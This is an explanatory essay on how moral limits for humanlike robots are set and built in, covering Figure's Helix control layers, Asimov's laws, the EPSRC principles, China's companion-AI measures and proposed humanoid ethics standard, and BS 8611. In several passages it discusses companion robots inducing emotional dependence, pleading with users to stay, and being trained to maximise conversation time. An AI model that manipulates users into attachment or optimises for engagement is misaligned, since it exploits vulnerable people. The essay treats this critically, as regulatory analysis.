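# Who sets the moral code of humanlike robots, and how the code is built in

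## What a robot's moral code consists of and who can write it

A humanlike robot is a physical robot built to resemble a person in body, face, voice or manner. Its moral code is the set of limits and priorities that govern what it may do or say to people. Parts of the code can be in a statute, a trained model, a list of sentences or the strength of a motor. Governments, standards bodies, AI developers, robot makers, owners and researchers can all write parts of it.

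### Robots in human shape

A humanoid is a robot with a humanlike body plan. The American company Figure makes one with two legs, two arms, hands and a screen for a face, according to its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*. An android is a humanoid that also looks like a person. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built silicone doubles of himself, called Geminoids, and his interviewer in Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026) at first mistook him, slumped behind his computer, for the machine. The wider class of humanoids is loose enough to include Ameca, a robot from the British firm Engineered Arts. It has a mobile, expressive face, but its makers left much of the machinery in view so that people would find it less creepy.

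It is hard to define which robots count as humanlike. Communications of the ACM reported on a scale of human likeness on which a Geminoid scored 92.6 and Jibo, a tabletop assistant, scored 1.4. The robots Nao and Pepper scored in the middle, and a scientist at their maker, SoftBank, objected that hair and eyebrows are features of androids, not humanoids. A study group of the engineering association IEEE gave up on defining humanoids. Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and co-authors, 2025), found that requiring any single feature, such as two legs or a head, excludes too many machines, while accepting any humanlike feature includes too many to be useful. The report recommends classifying all robots by physical ability, behaviour and use. Anyone writing a rule for "humanoids" therefore has to specify which machines it covers.

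Makers defend the human shape mainly on practical grounds. Figure's founder argues that building robots for the environments people already have, rather than building special environments for robots, allows one machine to do millions of tasks. He adds that the United States has over 10 million unsafe or undesirable jobs and too few people to fill them. Ameca's maker, Engineered Arts, cares most about the face. Will Jackson, who runs the company, says in *Should we be scared of human-like androids?* (Hughes, 2022) that he wanted a machine that can register a smile or a frown, because a screen and keyboard are a poor way to deal with an AI. Ishiguro builds copies of people to study what makes a presence feel human.

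The practical case for humanlike robots is open to dispute. In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) find few concrete uses so far. Bin handling by Agility Robotics' robots is a rare example. They accept, however, that robots for autistic children benefit from a humanlike form.

A factory arm works inside a guarded cell. Collaborative robots work near people, so they must avoid contact and limit their force if contact happens. These rules are harder to apply to humanoids. Current models average 163 cm and 66 kg, and one that loses its balance can fall on a toddler. Developers also intend future models to touch and hold people, for instance to help an elderly person out of bed, which Prather and Keller say goes beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. Rules about touch must cover when a robot may touch someone and whether that person consents, as well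 as how much force it may use.

Jackson says that people who see humanlike behaviour infer a humanlike mind, when in fact they are looking at "some code executing". He admits that a funny look from one of his own robots can make him attribute thoughts to it. Lemaignan and colleagues attribute the effect to the social habits people use with one another. A robot's gaze, tone and gestures trigger those habits, so people trust the robot before they have any evidence that it is reliable. In care work, people can become attached to a robot whose aims and data flows a distant company controls, and whose camera is recording them while its eye contact feels like attention.

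People who treat a machine as a partner may also expect it to behave as a decent partner would. Its makers then have to decide what decent behaviour is, a question that makers of a welding arm don't face. Ishiguro's group is building an android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent towards his family. The researchers argued at length about whether the android should be violent too. Ishiguro proposed that it should show Sōseki's good side, as a statue does.

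### Where a limit can sit

In ISO (2021), the international standard vocabulary for robotics, a robot includes its control system, the hardware and software that monitor and steer what the robot does. In a current humanoid, this system has layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from January 2026, describes three such layers.

System 2, the planner, takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and works out a sequence of goals. System 1 combines those goals with camera images, touch and the body's position, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. Together they form a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded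 and reloaded a dishwasher while moving around a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes with no human help.

A robot's low-level safety controller, if it has one, belongs at the bottom of such a stack, where it can stop or soften any movement the planner commands. System 0 instead handles balance and coordination, which this neural network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure calls the resulting motion safe and stable, but the announcement describes no separate program that checks an action for harm to a bystander. Lemaignan and colleagues think such programs are necessary. A model trained on safe data may still act unsafely, though many developers assume otherwise. Robots in homes and on streets keep encountering situations outside the data, and more training reduces the risk without removing it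 or providing any formal guarantee.

Suppose people want a care robot never to grip an arm hard enough to bruise it. A legislature can require this of the maker without specifying the method. The maker can train the robot's model only on gentle grips. A developer can put the limit into the prompt, the standing text that a language-based planner receives with each request. Engineers can add a program that blocks any planned force above a threshold, or they can fit motors too weak to bruise anyone. The owner might also have a setting that forbids touch altogether.

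These places differ in how firmly they enforce a limit. A weak motor limits the robot's force even when the planner is confused, but it also can't lift a patient out of bed. A developer can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but the prompt works only as far as the model follows it. Some limits work only in certain places. A motor can't stop a robot from telling a lonely man that it would miss him, so that limit has to be in the model, the prompt or a program that checks the robot's speech. The design of the stack also affects where a check can go. Helix's planner sends its goals to System 1 as numerical codes, so a program that reads English can't check what passes between the two layers. It has to check the instruction going in or a description of the movement coming out.

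Choosing where to put a moral rule in a robot also means choosing who writes it. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask whether a multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger when this delays its owner's chores, and whether that should be "an owner-specified setting". If it is, the owner decides whether the robot helps, and the stranger has no say.

### Asimov's laws and the idea of a moral machine

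The best-known moral code for robots is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, from his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

In 1942 no stored-program computer existed to run Asimov's laws, but their vocabulary was the more lasting obstacle. To program the First Law, an engineer has to turn "harm" into something a machine can detect. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might be hurt, or obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor wrote that robots'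 lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. Language models have since changed this part of the problem, because they can apply a written rule to a described scene. Google DeepMind has scored Asimov's laws this way.

A machine that understood the words would still have trouble with the laws. Moor points out that the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to block their owners' plans because most plans carry some risk. Asimov explored this problem himself in "Little Lost Robot", where robots work beside people who receive small, safe doses of radiation. The robots keep rushing in to save them, and the radiation destroys the robots, so the managers delete the First Law's clause about inaction. A robot could then drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and decide not to catch it.

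Asimov's robots consult rules before they act, and this gives them a definite place in Moor's classification of ethical agents:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are one, since they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is an example.
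- An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and can find a reasonable way through when principles conflict. Asimov's robots belong here.
- A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

One machine can be several of these at once. A care robot whose motors are too weak to bruise a patient is an implicit agent in that respect. If its planner also weighs a patient's refusal of medicine against the danger of a missed dose, it is at least a candidate for an explicit agent. Moor wanted builders to aim for explicit agents, and he proposed judging them by the justifications they give, since people disagree about the right answers. That test is less reliable now, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision, and the text need not reflect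 what produced the action. His other point, that being good at a decision doesn't settle whether a robot should be allowed to make it, holds up better. For example, a person may prefer to choose their own dinner even if a robot would choose it very well.

Machine ethics, the research field that tries to make machines act on moral considerations, studies how an explicit agent could acquire its ethics. *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, divides the field into three approaches, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Top-down approaches program an ethical theory into the robot, bottom-up approaches let it acquire its standards through machine learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids combine the two. Yale Scientific illustrates the choice with a robot that looks after elderly people. While the robot can do little on its own, its designers can foresee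 that a patient will refuse medication and program the response. Once it has so much freedom of action that they can no longer predict the outcomes, it needs some way to judge for itself.

For the refused medicine, a top-down designer might write that the robot must respect a refusal unless serious harm is likely, and would then have to define "serious". A bottom-up designer would collect many refusals that nurses or ethicists had already judged and use an algorithm to find the pattern. Writing the principle means taking one side in a moral disagreement, but anyone can read it and object. The learned pattern can be hard to inspect, but the people who picked and labelled the cases are still its authors.

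Allen and colleagues add a difficulty that affects both methods. Engineers are good at well-specified tasks, but nobody has a clear specification of moral behaviour. Separate firms and teams also build the components of a modern system, so perhaps no single person understands how the whole system will respond to something new.

### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010 two British funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The participants thought Asimov had addressed the wrong party. His laws tell robots how to behave, as if they were people, when it is people who design and use robots. The group put out five principles online in 2011, as rules for those who design, sell and use the machines. In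 substance they are:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use an illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
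5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues report that the fourth principle was the hardest to phrase. The group did not want to ban robots that seem to have feelings, because a robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet. But they worried that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that the toy has needs, and charge for them. They settled on a right to "lift the curtain" and find out what the machine really is. For the fifth principle, they suggested a register like the one Britain keeps for cars. They also deleted a phrase that would have let makers and owners build self-defence into a robot.

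Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) why they insisted so firmly on human responsibility. She recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. A company or government could exploit this by presenting the robot as the responsible party.

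The drafters offered the principles as a basis for debate, not as hard law. Their central claim is sound but incomplete. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that a robot's exact task within a larger system of people and machines may be hard to identify, and that giving human tasks to robots may affect how people assign responsibility. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. A register would give an injured person a name to start from, but it would not show that the person named did anything wrong.

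The principles also don't specify how a robot should act when nobody is supervising it. Allen and colleagues grant that a toaster that catches fire is not to blame, though its designers might be. But they argue that blaming designers is too little protection against a complex autonomous machine, which has to detect possible harm and choose its actions accordingly. A robot can be built to make these judgements while people remain liable for what it does.

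Any limit on a humanlike robot raises the questions of who decided it, what form it takes in the robot, and who is responsible when it fails. In its founding plan, for example, Figure promises not to place its humanoids in military work or in any role that requires harming humans. The company set this limit itself. The limit concerns which jobs Figure will take on, so it need not be built into the robot. The plan does not name anyone who would be responsible if a later owner used a robot in these ways.

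## China's ethics rules for humanoid robots

China makes more humanoid robots than any other country. Its factories produced over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an industry ministry official expects more than 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times (2026). Some are companions, such as the U1, which the Shenzhen firm UBTech launched in June 2026. It is an android with silicone skin, real hair and software for emotional conversation. Clubic's *La Chine veut un bouton pour couper le mode affectif des robots* gives its starting price as about 120,000 yuan, or nearly €15,000. UBTech markets it to single people as a remedy for loneliness and promises them unconditional love.

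Chinese ministries and industry bodies have produced several sets of rules for humanoid robots, and the rules differ greatly in legal force. The table ranks them by that force, treating the proposed standard as if it had been adopted.

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services (April 2026) | The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies | Binding since 15 July 2026 |
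| Mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with robot makers, universities and public bodies | A proposal to draft it is open for comment |
| Ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots (30 November 2026) | A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, for the Ministry of Science and Technology | Official guidance |
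| National standard system for humanoid robots (February 2026) | More than 120 institutes, companies and users, under the industry ministry | A framework for future standards |
| Shanghai governance guidelines for humanoid robots (July 2024) | Shanghai industry and legal associations | Voluntary |

### Binding rules for AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, wrote the Interim Measures for chatbots and other AI companions. The law firm Latham & Watkins went through them article by article in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to sustain emotional interaction with the public in China. Providers must not induce emotional dependence, which roughly means relying on the machine for emotional support in a way that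 harms the user or is hard to stop. They also must not design a service to replace real social relationships. They must tell users they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave as soon as they ask. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

The definition depends on what the service does, and it covers text, images, audio, video and other formats. On that wording, the Measures have applied since 15 July 2026 to companion robots whose makers offer the public a continuing emotional relationship with them. This would seem to include a U1 that chats with its owner every evening. The Measures exempt work assistants, customer service and other services without ongoing emotional interaction, so they would not cover a humanoid that moves bins or answers questions at a bank counter.

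The Measures are poorly suited even to companion robots. The duties concern conversation and data, and none addresses physical contact between a robot and its user. App stores must check a provider's safety filing before listing an app, but a robot sold in a showroom may never go through an app store. The industry ministry helped issue the Measures in April, but in December it still described humanoids as a sector without unified, binding ethical rules.

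An authority usually starts with a warning and an order to correct the fault. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authority can stop the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. The ordinary maximum is less than the price of one U1, so a robot maker has more to fear from an order to stop the service than from the fine.

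Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) explains that the Measures leave providers to judge what counts as "sustained emotional interaction". Faced with this vague term and a deadline, the companies behind Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down all user-built personas with ten days' notice. Some people lost companions modelled on dead relatives. A robot maker could do the same overnight with a software update, leaving the owner with an expensive robot that has a different character.

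### Guidance and voluntary rules

The science ministry's guidelines cover the research and development of robots of any shape that perceive, decide and act by themselves in changing surroundings. According to the technology site IT之家, developers should match the strictness of human supervision to the robot's autonomy. They should reassess the risks after a major technical update or a move into a new setting, and repeat the ethics review if necessary. The guidelines also place final responsibility on humans, and partners in a joint project must agree in advance who is responsible for what.

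Developers who ignore the guidelines face no stated penalty. The guidelines could still matter, because a binding regulation of March 2026 requires organisations whose AI work carries ethical risks to set up ethics committees and hold reviews. Some work that affects people's emotions, behaviour or health also needs an expert review. A committee reviewing a companion robot can now use the guidelines as an official list of points to check.

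China's standard system for humanoid robots is a framework for standards that others will write. Its main aims are to lower costs, let robots from different manufacturers work together, and speed the move from prototype to mass sale, according to Liarokapis's *China Introduces National Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026). In a related draft guideline of August 2026, the industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on ethical requirements and on assessing a robot's social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

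The Shanghai guidelines came first and have the least force. Under them, makers should ensure that humanoids protect human dignity and do not threaten human safety. Two national industry bodies made similar appeals in July 2026, within days of the U1's launch. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地行業組織倡議為情感陪伴人形機器人制定安全規範* (2026) reports that they urged makers of emotional companions to apply ethical requirements to advertising as well as design. Such a requirement might restrain advertising that promises unconditional love, but companies can disregard these appeals.

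### A proposal to draft a mandatory standard

On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced that it would seek comments on a project to write a mandatory national standard called "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". Under China's Standardization Law, firms may not make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard.

This standard does not exist yet. According to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026), the ministry has only published a plan to open a project. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December. Drafting may then take 18 months, according to the newspaper ABC Color, so a text would be ready around the middle of 2028.

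Several reports describe the rules as further along than a proposal. CNN's story, reprinted in Entre Líneas' *¿Hacer match con un androide?*, refers to a draft of the rules, and HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* dates these "draft rules" to 4 December. A draft would give objectors specific clauses and thresholds to criticise, but the proposal lists only the subjects that the clauses should cover.

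When 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, approved 29 other mandatory standards projects in July, it told the responsible ministries to organise drafting, consultation and technical review. If this project follows the same normal procedure, the public will get a second chance to comment, this time on actual wording, before the standard takes effect.

The ethics standard is one of nine proposed standards; the others include standards on electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography, sensitive personal data and data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The ethics standard is for humanoids that work close to people in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services. The ministry says that no foreign government or international organisation has set similar standards. This is true only of mandatory standards, because British and international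 bodies have published voluntary ones on robot ethics.

### What an engineer would have to build

The Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists the duties that the ministry has in mind. An engineer can tell roughly from the list which parts and programs a robot would need, but the drafters have not yet written the definitions that will determine how well those parts have to work.

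China's draft rules would require a humanoid to keep telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. Reports differ on how often the reminder must come. Global Times describes it as continuous, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) says the robot must identify itself at each start and then periodically. A permanent mark or light on the body is the simplest solution. A blind user would need speech instead, but an announcement every minute would be intrusive, especially in a bedroom. Engineers would also have to stop the language model from claiming to be human when a user asks, even if the robot's body carries a visible mark. The drafters also need to decide whether visitors and passers-by have a right to the reminder, and what a maker should do for a person with dementia who forgets it.

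The British group that wrote principles for roboticists in 2011 wanted people to be able to find out what a machine is, but under the Chinese proposal they would know without asking. The science ministry's guidelines go further and tell developers not to deliberately imitate a human identity in ways that cause mistakes. A strict reading could exclude some androids. The Chinese company HokMind has shown robots whose faces are almost indistinguishable from real ones at a distance, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). An ethics committee might accept such a face if the robot carried a conspicuous mark, or it might object to the face itself.

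The user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact before it happens. The maker would need software that predicts which part of the body a planned movement will touch, and a gate that holds the movement until the user agrees. In a layered system like Figure's Helix, the gate would have to check the original instruction or the planned path of the hand. The robot should also recognise when someone withdraws consent, perhaps with a flinch or a push, and stop.

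Much depends on how the drafters define "intimate". People differ on whether a hug is intimate, and a care robot that washes a patient touches the same parts of the body as a sex robot. The drafters will also have to settle whether one confirmation covers a single bath or a month of them, and whether ticking a box at purchase counts as "active" confirmation. Someone must be able to confirm on behalf of a child or a person with advanced dementia, or the robot could not wash them at all.

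Nancy Dai, who studies interactions between people and AI at City University of Hong Kong, told CNN that this duty is notable because touch has rarely been part of everyday dealings with AI. One company, HokMind, has already chosen to leave flexible sensors out of its robots' skin so that people would not use the machines specifically to satisfy men's needs. Such sensors would help a robot notice that it is touching someone, so leaving them out could make the proposed duty harder to meet.

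The user would also get a one-touch control that switches off the robot's emotional mode. Eastern Eye reports that the control could be physical or digital. An emergency stop is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the motors have stopped. The emotional mode is harder to isolate, because if one language model produces everything the robot says, its warm remarks come from the same network as its reminders about medicine. An engineer could disable emotion recognition, switch to a neutral face and voice, load a plainer prompt and block the memory of earlier conversations. The drafters would have to specify which of these steps the control must take.

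The debate about chatbots has produced one possible definition of an emotional interaction. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on China's cybersecurity standards committee. Under his test, an exchange is an emotional interaction if two of three conditions hold: the system is recognising emotions at that moment, the results change its output, and it speaks in a structured, empathetic style.

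Hong's test would leave a gap if the drafters used it to define a robot's emotional mode. If the control turned off emotion recognition, the robot would have no recognition results with which to change its output, so two of the test's three conditions would fail. Its emotional mode would then count as off, even though the robot could still speak tenderly to someone who is attached to it.

The rules would also bar robots from deliberately inducing users to depend on them, and would require makers to limit "excessive" emotional companionship. Engineers can test for some inducements by simulating thousands of goodbyes and counting how often the robot pleads with the user to stay. They could then retrain it or filter its speech until it stops. Excessive companionship is harder to test for, because it depends on the user's life as well as on the robot. Hours of use are easy to record but are a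 poor measure of it. A widow who talks to her robot for three hours a day and still sees her friends may be better off than a man who talks to his for forty minutes and no longer calls his sister. A home robot is also present all day, so it is unclear when the two hours of "continuous use" in the chatbot rules would begin.

Those rules offer no better measure of emotional dependence. Just Security points out that the safety assessment they require does not score dependence as a separate category. It is reflected only indirectly, for example in figures on how long people use the service. A questionnaire might measure it better, but someone would have to choose the score at which companionship becomes excessive. Constantly monitoring the owner's mood might detect dependence earlier, but would require collecting very intimate data. The ministry does not regard companionship as bad in itself.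 According to Eastern Eye, it wants makers to offer basic companionship without a paywall so that access is fair.

The privacy duties cover the robot's whole life. Makers would need to get informed consent for data collection, protect privacy automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as face scans, delete data within set time limits, and erase it irreversibly when the owner scraps the machine. Engineers can do this last step on the robot itself by encrypting everything with a key held in a secure chip and then destroying the key, which makes the stored data unreadable. Copies on a company's servers and anything a model has learned from the owner's conversations need separate treatment. Automatic protection in a bathroom is also awkward, because the robot must sense enough to identify the room before it can stop recording.

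Deletion also affects an owner's relationship with a companion robot. If the robot erases old conversations on schedule, it will lose what its owner told it about a dead husband. The drafters still have to set the time limits and reconcile them with the planned standard on data recording, because an investigator may need records deleted under a privacy rule.

Finally, each robot would carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an ethical incident to whoever is responsible. A maker could store a secret key in a chip that resists copying and record the matching number in a register. Beijing already has the beginnings of such a register in a platform that opened in June 2026 and can give each humanoid an identity from manufacture to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots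 Launched in Beijing* (2026).

The British drafters had suggested a similar register. However, a number identifies only the robot's body, and a companion robot's offensive remark may come from a model that its developer has since replaced. Investigators would therefore also need a record of which software was running and who controlled it. The proposal assigns duties to developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, but does not yet divide the blame among them when a robot with a valid identifier manipulates someone. Compensation for physical injury is a separate question of liability law.

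### A limit on what developers may train for

Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship may not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment an optimisation target, meaning a quantity that training tries to increase (温, Xinhua, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*). The rule therefore applies during development, before any robot has spoken to a customer.

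Suppose a developer gives each practice conversation the score

*score = h + w × t*

where *h* is the user's rating of how helpful the robot was, *t* is the length of the conversation in minutes, and *w* is the weight on length. Training adjusts the model so that its average score rises. If *w* is greater than zero, the model benefits from any habit that keeps people talking, such as a sad voice at bedtime, although nobody programmed that habit. The guidelines require *w* to be zero, and they equally forbid a term that rewards attachment.

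A rule against training robots to prolong use is easier to define than one against excessive companionship. An inspector could check it, but only with access to the training code, because two robots trained on different targets can behave alike in a short test. Training on user ratings alone could still increase attachment, since lonely users may give their highest ratings to the replies that bind them most. A company might also train two versions without aiming for longer use, then sell the one whose owners renew their subscriptions more often. The managers would then have selected for longer use even though the training code never mentions it. Whether the guidelines forbid this depends on how broadly an ethics committee reads "optimisation target".

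According to Global Times, the guidelines require developers to assess how hard it will be for a user to disengage, and to provide a way to exit the interaction and end the relationship. Developers must also take special measures against dependence and emotional manipulation in robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

Xinhua's list for the mandatory standard has no equivalent of the training rule. It includes a ban on inducing dependence, which concerns the robot's effect on its user, and mentions future rules on algorithms without giving their content. The drafters could add the training rule to those on algorithms, and a breach would then keep a product off the market. The Interim Measures already forbid providers of covered services to design them to induce addiction, and a reward for every extra minute of use would be strong evidence of such a design.

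### Who writes the standard

The companies that will have to obey the standard are helping to write it. The ministry says three leading Chinese makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are taking part in the drafting. ABC Color reports that public bodies and universities are also involved. Unitree shipped more humanoids last year than any competitor. The founders of Unitree and AgiBot are vice-chairs of the ministry's standards committee for humanoid robots.

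The ministry (工业和信息化部) planned that committee in 2024 as a group of industry and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities, with no seats for patients, care workers or consumers. Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, found the technology companies SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile among the participants, along with universities linked to the Chinese military. He argues that the ministry uses standards to serve security and industrial policy, partly by requiring domestic cryptography. A tamper-proof identifier protects an injured user and also gives the state a reliable way to track machines.

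There are good reasons to involve robot makers in writing the rules. They know whether they can separate an emotional mode from the rest of a robot's speech, how accurately a robot's hand can predict contact, and what a secure chip costs. An official without that knowledge might require a control that does nothing useful. UBTech also has long experience with standards. By April 2025 it had led or joined work on nearly 40 national and industry standards, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸批准人形機器人「國家標準」 包含環境感知、運動控制等要求*.

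UBTech also sells the U1, and its sales depend partly on how the drafters define "excessive". They could set the threshold just above what current products do, or count a control buried in a phone menu as "one-touch". Few outsiders would notice these technical-looking choices. Large firms may even welcome expensive requirements that keep smaller rivals out. So far, the firms have not obviously determined which subjects the standard covers, since a ban on inducing dependence and a switch for the emotional mode are both awkward for a company that promises unconditional love. Their influence over the definitions, which come next, is the greater danger.

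The Interim Measures went through a similar process, and the changes between the draft and the final text helped industry. The draft of December 2025 covered AI that engages in "emotional interaction with humans", which could have included almost any chatbot. The final text requires the interaction to be ongoing and exempts several kinds of service. The draft also required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their interactions. Singer and Sheehan expected officials to soften that clause, because nearly all the companies relied on such data. In the final text, the consent rule covers only sensitive personal information. These differences don't prove that companies wrote the changes, and the narrower scope is arguably better law.

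The ministry is also responsible for growing the industry it proposes to restrain, and in June 2026 it helped launch a programme to create the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids. Researchers told CNN that the government may also worry about falling marriage and birth rates, and so about anything that makes single life too comfortable. An official with that worry might call a contented single owner "excessively" attached to a robot even if the attachment has done the owner no harm.

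A broader membership could correct some of these biases. Care workers would know which kinds of touch patients find humiliating, and people who live with companion robots could describe how it feels when one changes overnight. For now, the public can take part only by commenting during the week that ends on 9 December. The ministry allowed about a month for comments on its August guideline for the standard system, which contains no duties as personal as these. People can use the one-week period to argue that the standard should include a training rule or that users should join the drafting group. They cannot challenge the meaning of "intimate" or "excessive" until the consultation on the text, and by then the makers may have spent more than a year on the definitions.

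## Voluntary standards from BSI, IEEE and ISO

China's industry ministry wants an ethics standard that every humanoid must meet by law. Existing robot ethics standards are voluntary, so a firm can ignore them unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them. BSI, the British national standards body, published a guide to robot ethics in 2016. The engineering association IEEE followed with a series on ethics in design. ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, is now writing safety requirements for robots that have to balance, which include most humanoids.

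### How committees write a standard

Anyone can propose a new British standard to BSI. An IEEE project begins when the association's standards board authorises it, and an ISO project usually begins with a proposal from a national body or an existing committee. The proposer has to show that existing standards leave a gap. Those who proposed the ISO standard for balancing robots argued that the rules for driverless trucks excluded such machines, that the rules for industrial robots did not deal with the risks of moving about, and that the rules for personal care robots did not apply in factories.

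A committee of volunteers, whose employers usually pay for their time, then writes the text. At ISO, experts draft it in a working group. According to ISO (2026), a committee draft then circulates within the technical committee for that subject. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard. Member countries' national bodies vote on it, and at least 75% of those voting must approve. The national bodies then confirm the final text in another vote.

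ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a substantial issue. Not everyone has to agree, but the committee does have to work through serious objections. This gives even a small group some power to change the text, but only if someone on the committee represents it.

A voluntary standard can become binding. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told an industry conference that standards are not law, but that firms have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. Certification means that an independent body checks a product against the standard. A hospital could also write a standard into its purchase contract. Legislators can refer to a standard in a law, or treat compliance as evidence that a product is safe, as European product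 rules do with some standards.

### BS 8611 and ethical risk

Safety engineers have long used risk assessment. They list what could go wrong, judge how likely and how serious it is, and change the design to reduce the danger. The British standard BS 8611 extends this method to harms other than injury. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, calls BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. The standard incorporates the 2011 British principles for people who design, sell and use robots.

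*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) gives the standard's main definitions. An *ethical harm* is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an *ethical hazard* is a potential source of such harm. An *ethical risk* is the probability of the harm, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. A mitigation is any change that removes or reduces the risk. For example, a camera in a bedroom is a hazard. The risk depends on how often it records and what it captures, and a lens cover is one mitigation.

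The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of trust, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. For each risk, the standard includes advice on how to mitigate it and how to check that the mitigation works.

BSI issued a draft revision in October 2022. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), came out the following March and has 30 pages. BSI intends it mainly for designers and managers and charges £232 for a copy.

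BS 8611 is a guide that gives recommendations rather than requirements, so a firm cannot claim to comply with it or be certified against it. A care home that wanted to make it binding on a supplier would have to specify in the contract what the supplier must deliver, such as a written ethical risk assessment and proof that the mitigations work.

### A robot that its user takes for a friend

In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) imagined Ari, a humanoid with a touchscreen and a controllable gaze, as a home assistant that monitors a person's activity and facial expressions. When it detects possible loneliness, it offers to set up a video call with a relative. To find hazards, they adapted a technique from safety engineering. They took a function of the robot, applied a guide word such as "more", "late" or "opposite", and asked what would happen if the robot differed from the user's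 expectations in that way.

Under "more", Ari interrupts more often than the user expected. The user might read the interruptions as concern and friendship, and come to prefer Ari to people who seem less concerned. The group matched this to robot addiction, a hazard on the BS 8611 list. The same function had other hazards. A user who never has to place a call might forget how. If Ari wrongly judges someone to be lonely, they might start to doubt their own feelings. The group did not find this last hazard in BS 8611.

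The design team then has to rate the risk. Winfield and Winkle rate risks as high, medium or low. For a hypothetical robot teddy bear, they gave a medium rating to both obsessive play and a child's belief that the bear has feelings for her.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) analysed the responses of 14 residents of two retirement villages who met the humanoid Pepper for eight teaching sessions over four weeks. Two residents scored high for attachment to the robot, seven medium and five low. Attachment did not appear to grow over time, and whether Pepper displayed emotions made no apparent difference.

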